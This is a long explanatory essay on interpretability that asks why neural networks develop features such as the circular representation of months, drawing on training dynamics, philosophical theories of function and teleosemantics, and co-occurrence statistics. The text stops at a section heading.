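# Explaining a neural network's internal concepts by the training pressures that made them useful

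## Features, training and four ways to ask why a feature is there

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose a task and a body of data, start the weights at random values and run a training procedure that adjusts them until the network does the task well. This procedure does not produce a description of how the trained network works. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain this by examining the network's internals. Much of it concerns features, which are internal states that track something recognisable in the input, such as the month of the year or the end of a quotation.

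Finding a feature raises the question of why the network has it. Some features exist because training made them useful, given what the network had to predict, what the data looked like or how little room the network had to store information. Others exist for different reasons, and telling them apart requires some understanding of what training does.

### How training sets the weights

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a training run into four ingredients. The architecture is the network's arrangement of simple operations. The data is the set of examples. The task is expressed as an objective, a quantity that training minimises or maximises. For a language model, a network that continues text, the objective is usually the error in predicting the next word. The learning rule determines how the weights change in response to the objective.

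The network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists, called activations, vary with the input, whereas the weights are fixed after training. Features are states of the activations, but training adjusts only the weights, so it can create a feature only indirectly.

The standard learning rule is gradient descent. Write θ for all the weights together, *t* for the step number and *L* for the loss, which is the size of the error with the weights as they stand. One step is then

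$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

The gradient ∇*L* is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the minus sign points the step in the direction that lowers the loss.

For example, a network might have a single weight *w* and multiply its input by *w*. It is trained on one example, in which the input is 2 and the right output is 6. The loss is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)². If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is 4(2*w* − 6) = −16, so raising *w* lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, the output is 5.2 and the loss drops to 0.64. The next step raises *w* to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3.

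A language model does the same with billions of weights at once. Nothing in the formula refers to months or quotations, so if a state that tracks the month appears, it is because a long series of downhill steps happened to build it. A training pressure is anything that makes one internal arrangement more likely than another: the objective, the data, the task, the network's limited capacity or the optimiser (the version of the learning rule used).

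### How researchers find a feature and test it

The activations at one layer form a list of, say, a thousand numbers, which is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is usually a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the network represents the corresponding property.

One way to look for a feature is with a probe. A researcher collects activations from inputs with a known property, such as which month a sentence mentions, and fits a simple function that predicts the property from the activations. If the function also works on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property. Researchers can only probe for properties they have already thought of.

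A sparse autoencoder needs no such guess. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation list *x* as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Its loss is

$$\|x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of dictionary items in use})$$

The matrix *E* turns *x* into a much longer list of strengths, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and *D* rebuilds *x* by adding up dictionary items weighted by those strengths. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises every item in use, with λ setting the balance. The count of items in use has no useful slope, so in practice people substitute a smooth approximation. Each dictionary item is a direction and a candidate feature. The researcher then looks at which inputs activate it.

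Neither method shows that the network uses what the method finds. To test that, researchers use ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of the network and measuring what gets worse. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ablated 28 neurons, or single units, in one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in the same block of that layer left accuracy at 86%. The second result makes the first convincing, since damage almost anywhere might hurt performance. Researchers also use a closely related method called patching, in which they overwrite some of the activations with values from a different input and check whether the output changes to match.

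Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that published claims often go beyond what these tests show. In their view, a successful probe shows only that the property can be decoded, and an ablation shows an effect only on the prompts tested. A sparse autoencoder gives one compact description of the activations, which may not be the only one.

### The circle of months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular features in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The activations for the twelve months lie around a circle in calendar order, with December next to January, and those for the days of the week form another circle.

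A circle needs two dimensions, so the smallest exact description would use two dictionary items at once. The sparsity penalty discourages that, so a sparse autoencoder tends to cover the circle with many similar items instead. Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping items that pointed in similar directions and looking at each group as a whole.

Engels and colleagues also tested the circle on prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 right, Mistral 7B got 125, and GPT-2, which also has the circle, got 10. When they moved the activation in Llama and Mistral to another month's place on the circle and set everything else to its average, the models' answers shifted towards the ones that fit the new month. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer.

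### Why researchers disagree about the word "feature"

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. Only the vehicle, such as the state in GPT-2 that tracks March, needs to be explained by training, because March itself would exist without GPT-2.

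Researchers also disagree about how much a vehicle must do to count as a feature. Joshi and colleagues use "feature" to mean simply a subspace of the activation space (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent), and they treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Many interpretability researchers mean something stronger, a variable that the network uses in its computation. Simon and colleagues describe this stronger notion as an informal working assumption and list a formal definition of "feature" among their ten open problems.

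The hardest disagreement is over whether a network has one correct set of features. Suppose a network sorts red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. A researcher could describe its activations with two features, colour and shape, or with four, one for each kind of object, and both descriptions may predict its behaviour equally well. This happens in practice with sparse autoencoders, where one broad feature can split into several narrow ones depending on the experimenter's settings, an effect known as feature splitting. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true decomposition, and would judge each decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

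If an item appears only in dictionaries of a certain size, the dictionary's size partly explains why it is there. The evidence for the month circle is stronger than for most features, because probes and sparse autoencoders both recover it and intervening on it changes the models' outputs.

### Tinbergen's four questions

"Why is it there?" is several questions at once. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen set out four questions to ask about any behaviour. He took three of them, causation, survival value and evolution, from Julian Huxley and added ontogeny, the development of the individual (Verhulst and Bolhuis, 2010). For a bird that sings in spring, the answers might be the hormones and muscles that produce the song, the mates and territory it helps the bird gain, the songs of ancestral species, and the weeks the bird spent listening to adults when it was young. All four answers can be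 true together, and confusion starts when someone treats an answer to one question as if it settled another.

The question of causation, or mechanism, is how the month circle works in the finished model. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic to get 14, and only then converting 14 to February. Their best evidence comes from patching. When they copied the relevant activations from "six months after August" into a plain addition problem, the model tended to output 14 or, oddly, 114, and never output a month. At the position where the model produces its answer, they could not reliably detect a circle until several layers after the addition. The earlier interventions still show that the circle carries information about which month the prompt mentions, but they don't show that the model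 adds six months by turning halfway round it, since the addition happens elsewhere. The finding covers one model, and how 14 is converted to February remains unexplained.

The question of survival value becomes what the circle did that training favoured, and an answer that explains a feature in this way is called a functional explanation. Calendar arithmetic is a poor candidate, because GPT-2 has the circle but can hardly do the arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) also reports the same circle in word embeddings, very simple models that do no arithmetic. They assign each word one fixed list of numbers and learn only from which words occur near which. The paper attributes the circle to the fact that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.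 Whether mirroring this pattern counts as doing something depends on what one means by a function.

An ontogenetic, or developmental, explanation describes how a feature took shape during training, including when the circle formed and in what order. Karkada and colleagues cite work in which language models learn simple pairwise word statistics before more complicated patterns, which would suggest that the circle forms early. The direct way to find out is to look at checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

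The remaining kind of explanation, evolutionary or genealogical, traces a feature to its ancestors and earlier uses and explains why it was kept at each stage. The addition machinery in Llama-3.1-8B may have such a history. Feucht and colleagues found that the neurons important for months, weekdays or hours were all among the 28 for plain addition, except for one neuron for clock times. This evidence comes from a finished network, so it cannot show which use came first, though it looks as though the model learned to add numbers and then reused the machinery for dates and times.

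### One training run, two biological analogies

Most interpretability work answers the question about mechanism. Simon and colleagues argue that the field has generally put describing what networks have learned ahead of explaining how and why they learned it, though they acknowledge exceptions such as studies of abrupt changes during training. They propose a research programme called learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of training that would predict measurable facts about a network's behaviour, weights and internal states. They want interpretability to be the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics its physics, and they adapt the biologists' saying that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, putting training in the place of evolution.

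This is a forecast more than a result. The regularities that learning mechanics has established so far mostly concern coarse totals, such as how the loss falls as models grow, and Simon and colleagues grant that a theory at that level cannot settle questions of meaning by itself. The month circle is among their better examples of the two fields meeting. (Karkada and Michaud, from the two papers on the circle, are among their co-authors.)

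The comparison with evolution is also awkward because growth and evolution are separate processes in biology, while training resembles both. An animal develops within one lifetime, whereas selection acts on a population over many generations. A training run has only one network, which changes continuously from random weights to the finished model. This resembles growth, but the run also builds and keeps arrangements because they lower the loss, which is the role selection plays in evolution. The network at step 10,000 is therefore both an earlier stage of the final model and something like its ancestor.

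So researchers have to use the same record of training to answer Tinbergen's questions about development, survival value and evolution, and they can easily confuse these questions. Seeing the circle form at a certain step tells a researcher when it arose, but isn't yet evidence that it arose because it helped, since gradient descent changes all the weights together and a useful change can produce a useless one as a side effect. A model does have ancestry in a fuller sense when it starts from another model's weights, as when a company trains a general model further for a special purpose.

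Networks are much easier to observe and experiment on than animals. As Simon and colleagues stress, researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and can rerun training with one factor changed. Training is still hard to explain because it is complex.

### What an answer could be used for

If the explanation of a feature is right, we should be able to use it to predict other features before looking for them. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the account of the month circle to other kinds of regularity. They used the way chords follow one another in 371 Bach chorales to calculate how a simple embedding model should arrange the 24 major and minor chords. The arrangement it learned matched with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. Other researchers had already reported a circle of chords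 in trained models, so this is more a test of fit than a forecast. Their work on stars and other celestial objects is closer to a forecast. Earlier work had found that language models represent these objects on a sphere. The theory implies finer patterns on top of the sphere, and Storan and colleagues found them in five of the seven models they examined.

An explanation would also help predict whether another model will have the same feature. If calendar arithmetic produced the month circle, only models that can do the arithmetic should have it. If the circle comes from the way people write about months, nearly any model that learns from ordinary text should have it. The evidence from GPT-2 and the word embeddings favours the second explanation.

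The most practical use would be to change training to strengthen or remove a feature, but a roughly correct explanation may not be enough for that. The circle comes from how months occur together, yet when Karkada and colleagues trained word embeddings without any sentence that mentions two months, the circle survived at moderate embedding sizes. Many other words vary with the season, and they carry enough information about the time of year to put the months back in order.

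## What it means for a feature to have a function

A functional explanation says that a feature exists because of what it does. This idea needs clarifying, because any part of a complicated system does many things. A heart pumps blood, and it also makes a thumping sound that doctors use to check its health. Most people would say that hearts are for pumping and not for thumping, but explaining why is harder. Philosophers have given several answers, and the same feature of a neural network can have a function according to one answer but not another.

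### Role, selected and deployment functions

Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that functions belong to the analysis of systems, which breaks down a complex activity of the whole system into the activities of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a part's function, on this view, as its contribution to the activity being analyzed. This role function helps explain how a system does something, and it doesn't depend on the part's history. It does depend on which activity is being analyzed. The heart's thumping has no role in circulating blood, but it does have one in how a doctor detects a faulty valve.

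Most ablation experiments measure role functions. The one by Feucht and colleagues is good evidence that 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B have a role function in how the model does addition. This evidence doesn't depend on knowing how the model was made.

The drawback is that role functions leave little room for malfunction. If a part's function is something the part can do, a part that can't do it doesn't have that function, and so can't be failing at it. Some defenders of Cummins's approach answer that biology doesn't need a notion of malfunction. Others define malfunction as statistically unusual behaviour.

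A selected function depends on history. Larry Wright pointed out in 1973 that calling pumping the function of the heart is close to saying that hearts are there in order to pump. In Ruth Millikan's and Karen Neander's theories, an item's function is whatever past selection favoured things of its type for doing. Under Neander's 1991 definition, written for physiology, doing Z is a function of an item X in an organism O if earlier items of X's type did Z, this contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors (their success in passing on their genes, counting copies in relatives), and it caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind X. Ancestral hearts kept their owners alive by pumping, not by making a noise, so pumping is the heart's function.

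Selected functions explain why an item exists, and they allow for malfunction. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because the function comes from what earlier pineal glands did. But evidence for selected functions is harder to get, because ablating a feature in a finished network shows only what the feature does now. To establish a selected function, a researcher would have to show that the feature already had the relevant effect during training, and that it would have weakened or never formed without that effect. The most direct test is to rerun training with the benefit removed and see whether the feature still appears.

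*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that functions in AI should not be defined etiologically, that is, by causal history. Networks are artefacts, which people make and use for purposes. A system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to the deployment function of the whole system. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next word. Showing that a component has a deployment function requires evidence of what people use the system for and of what the component contributes to that use.

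Engineers don't design the internal parts of a neural network and often have no idea what those parts do. Hurshman argued in *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024) that the parts have no functions derived from intentions, because such functions require beliefs about how the parts work, which the engineers lack. *Doing without etiological functions* replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and the minerals serve that purpose by forming the plates. On the paper's account, this is enough to give the minerals a function.

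The example shows that a purpose for the whole can extend to parts that nobody understands. It is less convincing as evidence that history is irrelevant. If Roman builders kept using this recipe because harbours made with it lasted, the minerals also have something like a selected function, which may be why they seem to be there for a reason.

According to the paper, deployment functions also allow for malfunction, because the system is supposed to behave in a certain way and a component that doesn't make its usual contribution is failing. The definition as worded doesn't quite allow for this, because a component has a function only if it contributes. A component that stopped contributing altogether would therefore have lost its function rather than failed at it. Role functions have the same problem. The obvious fix is to say that the component *normally* contributes, but the definition would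 then need a standard for what is normal.

Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, raises a problem for theories of mental content that replace history with a system's present dispositions. If the dispositions depend on the system's actual circumstances, any interference can remove them, and the content with them. If they depend on standard circumstances, design or past selection most plausibly determines which circumstances are standard. An account based on deployment functions can at least use design for this, but one based only on role functions can use neither design nor past selection.

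### Does gradient descent select anything?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, and Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, all treat training as a form of selection. Spelled out, the argument that training gives features selected functions has four premises:

1. A part has the selected function of doing Z if a past process of selection, or of learning that resembles selection, produced or kept it because it did Z.
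2. Some features lowered the loss during training by doing something in particular, such as tracking the month.
3. Gradient descent built or kept those features because they lowered the loss.
4. Building or keeping a feature for that reason counts as selection, or resembles it closely enough.

If all four are true, those features have selected functions. Whether a feature lowered the loss is an empirical matter, and researchers have to check it case by case. Whether gradient descent kept the feature *because* of this is harder to establish than it looks. When the learning rate η is small, one step changes the loss *L* by approximately

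$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

where *w*ᵢ is the *i*th weight. Every weight has its own term in the sum, so gradient descent does adjust each weight according to that weight's effect on the loss. But a feature depends on many weights at once, and the formula contains no term for features, so it leaves room for useless side effects.

The weakest premise is that this process counts as selection. In natural selection, organisms vary, some leave more descendants than others, and that difference explains why later organisms have the traits they do. When a step of gradient descent moves a weight from 1 to 2.6, it modifies a single network rather than selecting it over another network whose weight was 0.

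Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related difference, that mutations are random whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss. They think this is irrelevant because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They seem right about randomness, since hearts would still be for pumping if useful mutations had been more common than harmful ones. But the missing competitors are a separate problem, and a goal for the whole network doesn't by itself determine what any one part is for.

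Developers might provide the competition, since they try many designs and keep the ones that work. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this makes networks products of selection at least as much as other artefacts are. However, developers choose between whole models, and hardly ever because of a particular feature. Training might also count as competition, because a gradient in effect compares the network with versions whose weights are slightly different. But those versions are hypothetical, and a selected function is supposed to depend on events that happened.

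Justin Garson gives a better reply by loosening the notion of selection. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, differential retention is enough, meaning that some items persist and others don't, even if none reproduces. He intends this to cover selection among connections in the brain. In an artificial network, the competition is then among the network's own parts. The weights start random, so the parts differ from the beginning, and training strengthens some while others fade. Many engineers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and makes it harder for useless connections to persist.

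Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues in which a network learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Within a single training run, the network first memorised particular examples and later moved to a general method. On Garson's account, this looks much like one arrangement displacing a rival.

A feature doesn't have a function just because training retained it. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach, but nobody thinks that being hard is their function. Gradient descent also reshapes a feature continuously, which makes it difficult to say exactly what has survived from step 10,000 to step 20,000.

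Nicholas Shea's theory of representation fits training better because it doesn't depend on competition between items. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains how the theory would apply to language models. According to Shea, a system's dispositions to behave as it does can be stabilised by natural selection, by contributing to the system's own persistence, or by learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if past outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the disposition to produce the behaviour. This can happen in a single network, because the loss measures the error in its output and the update makes better outputs more likely.

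The account is primarily about behaviour, so applying it to a feature takes another step. A feature would get its function by helping to produce the behaviour that feedback stabilised. Researchers can test for this with ablation, as long as they also ablate the feature in checkpoints from when feedback was stabilising the behaviour.

Networks have no genotype, so none of their features has a selected function under Neander's definition, though many probably do under Garson's or Shea's wider accounts. Both wider accounts still hold that a feature can be there partly because of an effect it had earlier, and this causal claim is the important part for explaining features. Gradient descent can make it true with only one network. Whether to call that process "selection" is mostly a question of vocabulary.

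### Three cases where the definitions disagree

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that a creature exactly like him, down to the last atom, comes into existence by sheer luck. Philosophers call it Swampman, and Hundertmark describes it as by far the scariest threat to theories that base mental content on history. Coelho Mollo and Millière construct a version for language models. Someone sets the weights of a new network at random, and by an extraordinary coincidence they match those of a fully trained chatbot. (With eight billion weights of 16 bits each, there are 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, so this will not happen.)

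Any experiment on the two finished networks would give the same results, so they share all their role functions, but only the trained one has selected functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, and add that without a history there is no principled way to say which of the duplicate's outputs are mistakes. The duplicate's components would have no deployment functions until somebody used it for something. If a company used it as a chatbot, they would have the same deployment functions as the original's components.

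Critics find it hard to believe that two physically identical systems could represent different things. This objection has some force against a theory of meaning, but very little against functional explanation. If an exact duplicate of a trained model arose by chance, it would have a feature that tracks the month only by luck, as a theory of selected functions implies. An ordinary copy of a model is different because the original's training determined the copy's weights.

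Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the duplicate would begin to acquire functions with even a brief period of further training. Their own account suggests that it might need less than that, because they also argue that a model working through examples in a prompt can optimise an implicit objective, and so select patterns of activation without any change to its weights. If so, the duplicate could start acquiring functions from its first suitable prompt. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, similarly suggests that Swampman's brain would start fitting his thoughts to his surroundings as soon as he looked around.

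A feature can help with a task even if training did not keep it for that task. The month circle in Mistral 7B may be an example. It has a role function in the model's answers to calendar questions, but evidence from word embeddings suggests that calendar arithmetic isn't why it is there. If people use the model as a calendar assistant, the circle also has a deployment function, with no matching selected function.

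Clean examples of this are rarer than one might expect, because training usually continues after a feature becomes useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selection can maintain a trait that every member of a species already has, by removing new harmful mutations. Gradient descent can maintain a by-product in a network in a similar way. Once the by-product starts to lower the loss, changes that damage it raise the loss, and gradient descent tends to move away from them. The feature then has a selected function that explains why it stayed, though not why it formed. A use that begins only after training has ended can't explain either.

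The definitions give the most clearly different results when people train a network for one task and use it for another. For example, a hospital might use a model trained to predict text to suggest diagnoses from case notes. One of the model's features tracks the symptoms that medical writing usually mentions alongside a certain disease, so it misses patients whose symptoms writers seldom describe. If training kept the feature because it helped predict medical text, the feature performs its selected function well but fails at its deployment function, which could harm patients. Its role function depends on whether the researcher chooses to analyse text prediction or diagnosis, and Cummins's definition does not specify which to choose.

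*Doing without etiological functions* argues that deployment functions suit interpretability better. Researchers mostly look inside networks to predict failures, fix them and build models that serve people better, and the present use is what matters for those purposes. This is a fair point about debugging, but the hospital's use can't explain why the feature exists, because the feature came first. It also doesn't indicate why the feature fails on these patients in particular, which anyone who knew what training had favoured could have guessed.

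### Are features about the world or about the text?

Even if a feature has the selected function of tracking something, it may be unclear what that something is. A state that responds to mentions of March could be about the month, or only about the word "March" and the words that tend to appear near it. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that use functions to settle such questions. In the versions most often applied to AI, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. This allows a representation to be wrong. A person who mistakes a small fox for a cat has a false belief if the belief has the function of indicating cats. If the belief were instead about whatever causes it, it would be a true belief about "a cat or a small fox".

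Even in animals, it can be unclear what a neuron represents. Some neurons in a toad's brain fire when a fly goes past. Neander, as Goldstein and Levinstein report, holds that they represent small, dark, moving objects. *Doing without etiological functions* describes the same case in frogs, but says the neurons represent flies. Both descriptions fit the animals' evolutionary history, since the neurons responded to small dark objects, and this was useful because the objects were often flies. The same difficulty arises in language models, where features respond to words instead of small dark objects.

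Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) argue that a feature can be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. What people write depends on what the world is like, so text carries information about the world. This connection is indirect, but so are many of the connections between people and the things they talk about. Most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they rely on what others have told them.

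The history condition is harder, since training on text rewards the right word and not the true one. Their main argument concerns preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers. They imagine judges who rank answers purely by how accurate they are. A common method called direct preference optimisation then trains the model to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{p_0(b)}\right]\right)$$

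Here *a* is the answer the judges preferred and *b* is the one they rejected. The model's current probabilities for them are *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*), and *p*₀ denotes the probabilities before tuning. The constant β sets the scale, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as *a* becomes more likely relative to *b* than it was before tuning. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, this favours internal states that help the model give true answers, whose truth depends on the state of the world.

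Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as tuning for accuracy could make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, when pre-training (the initial training on next-word prediction) is what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that meaning doesn't depend on impressiveness, since even simple animals have internal states with meaning. This answers the objection but also limits their claim. Tuning for accuracy gives a function only to the states that it builds or keeps because they improve accuracy, and Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this may hold only in the domains where the tuning emphasised accuracy.

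Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pre-training. They argue that there are vastly more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network can track the situation more efficiently than it can memorise the descriptions. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Their probes used its activations to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues then found directions in the activations for whether a square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they flipped a piece from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking the board, but grant that few domains are as orderly as a board game.

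*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from teleosemantics but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that current models have trouble meeting the theory's requirement of a selection history. According to the paper, features in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in annotations of the model's outputs.

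The best case for this view is that if the text had been the same and the world different, training would have produced the same loss, gradients and features. Preference tuning doesn't change this, because the formula above contains the judges' choices but no term for the facts. If the judges share a false belief, tuning favours states that track that belief.

A frog's history was different, because a frog that caught only specks of dirt would have starved, even if the specks looked like flies. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that selection shaped for feeding and fleeing, but loses its explanatory force for systems whose training rewards adequate language and is connected to the world through human raters. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further and argues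 that if large language models had any beliefs, those beliefs would be about correlations between tokens, the words and word-parts that models process.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that holding the text fixed is artificial. If the world had been different, people would have written different things, and careful judges would have given different verdicts. They also insist that a connection to the world that depends on humans is still a connection. This is reasonable, but it shows only that the features carry information about the world. The other side can accept that and still disagree about what training kept the features for.

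Cases where the text and the world disagree would help show which of them a feature tracks. If most writers repeat a misconception, a model that repeats it too will predict their text well. Pre-training reinforces that repetition, so it is more natural to say that the feature tracks what people write than that it tracks the facts badly. Othello-GPT can't distinguish the two, because the list of moves determines the position on the board, so a state that tracks what the list implies also tracks the board. For pre-training on ordinary text, then, the ICML paper's position is stronger. For preference tuning, much depends on whether the judges checked the answers or relied on what they already believed.

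Training on physical actions would considerably weaken the case that features represent text. In a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models such as Gemini Robotics, which are trained on a combination of images, language, bodily states and records of movement. They argue that some internal states persist in these models because they help the system choose actions that work. Whether a robot's hand closes on a cup doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. They also allow that the contents of networks may be partly or wholly alien, so a feature might track something useful for prediction that matches no human concept. In that case, neither "March" nor "the word 'March'" would be the right description.

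The ICML paper argues that a system can have cognitive competence relevant to the world, at least in the case of understanding, without states directed at the world. So a feature that is only about co-occurrence might still support good answers about the calendar, and good answers alone won't show what the feature is about. Small models offer a more controlled way to study the question. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) uses them to study a theory of which representations training favours, in a setting where researchers can observe the relevant quantities directly. It would also be feasible to train models of that size on texts that misdescribe a simple world in known ways, and then see whether their features match the texts or the world.

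## Explaining a feature by the statistics of the data

The month circle is one of the few features whose shape researchers can calculate from text without looking inside a network. They start from how often pairs of words occur near each other and use no calendar arithmetic. This makes the circle a good test of how far the statistics of the data can explain a feature, and of whether such an explanation also shows what the feature was useful for.

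### How counting word pairs produces a circle

Karkada and colleagues worked with word embeddings because the mathematics of training them is unusually well understood. Write *P*ᵢ for the probability of word *i* and *P*ᵢⱼ for the probability of finding words *i* and *j* near each other (within 16 words, with closer pairs counting for more). If the two words had nothing to do with each other, *P*ᵢⱼ would equal *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix *M*\* records the departure from that:

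$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

An entry is positive if the words attract each other, negative if they avoid each other and zero if they are independent. Training the embeddings comes close to minimising

$$\|WW^\top - M^\star\|^2$$

where row *i* of *W* is the list of numbers for word *i*. The matrix *WW*ᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of lists, which is large when two words point the same way. Training therefore pushes the dot product of two words towards their entry in *M*\*.

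An embedding usually has far fewer dimensions than there are words, so it can't match every entry. The best it can do is to keep the strongest patterns in the matrix, which are its top eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns one number to each word, in such a way that multiplying by the matrix only rescales the whole pattern. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue λ, and a large one means that the pattern accounts for a lot of the matrix. For a pattern *v* with a positive eigenvalue, the coordinate of word *i* is

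$$W_{i\mu} = v_\mu(i)\sqrt{\lambda_\mu}$$

where μ numbers the patterns from strongest to weakest.

Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March attract each other as strongly as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Each month's row of the matrix is then the previous month's row moved along by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are always sines and cosines, whatever the entries are. The reason is that a sine wave moved along by a month is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so a matrix that treats all months alike has no way to mix one frequency with another. If *m* runs from 0 for January to 11 for December, the embedding of month *m* is

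$$\Big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; \dots\Big)$$

The first two coordinates go round a circle once a year, and the next two go round twice. The entries of the matrix affect only the amplitudes *a*ₙ. In Wikipedia the attraction between months fades roughly exponentially as the interval grows, and in that case

$$a_n \approx \text{constant} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

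where σ is larger the more slowly the attraction fades. Slow waves get the largest amplitudes, so the circle is the most visible part of the arrangement. The twice-yearly wave bends it into a saddle, which people in the field compare to a Pringle.

### The same calculation for four seasons

A smaller example is easy to check by hand. Let each season have similarity 1 to itself, 0.2 to its two neighbours and −0.6 to the opposite season. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is

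$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 & -0.6 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 1 & 0.2 & -0.6\\ -0.6 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & -0.6 & 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) contrasts winter with summer. When the matrix is multiplied by this pattern, the winter row gives 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, the spring row gives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and the summer and autumn rows give −1.6 and 0. The result is 1.6 times the original pattern, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.6. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts spring with autumn, has the same eigenvalue. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 0.8, and the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.

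Scaling the two leading patterns to length 1 and multiplying them by √1.6 gives the embedding. Winter is at (0.89, 0), spring at (0, 0.89), summer at (−0.89, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.89), each a quarter turn from the season before. The constant pattern adds a third coordinate of 0.45 to all four, which doesn't separate them. With that coordinate included, the dot product of winter and summer is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, as it should be.

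The seasons form a circle because neighbouring seasons are more alike than opposite ones. If every season instead had a similarity of 0.2 to each of the others, including the opposite one, the eigenvalues would be 1.6 for the constant pattern and 0.8 for the other three, and the seasons would sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, all equally far apart.

### Checks on real text and on language models

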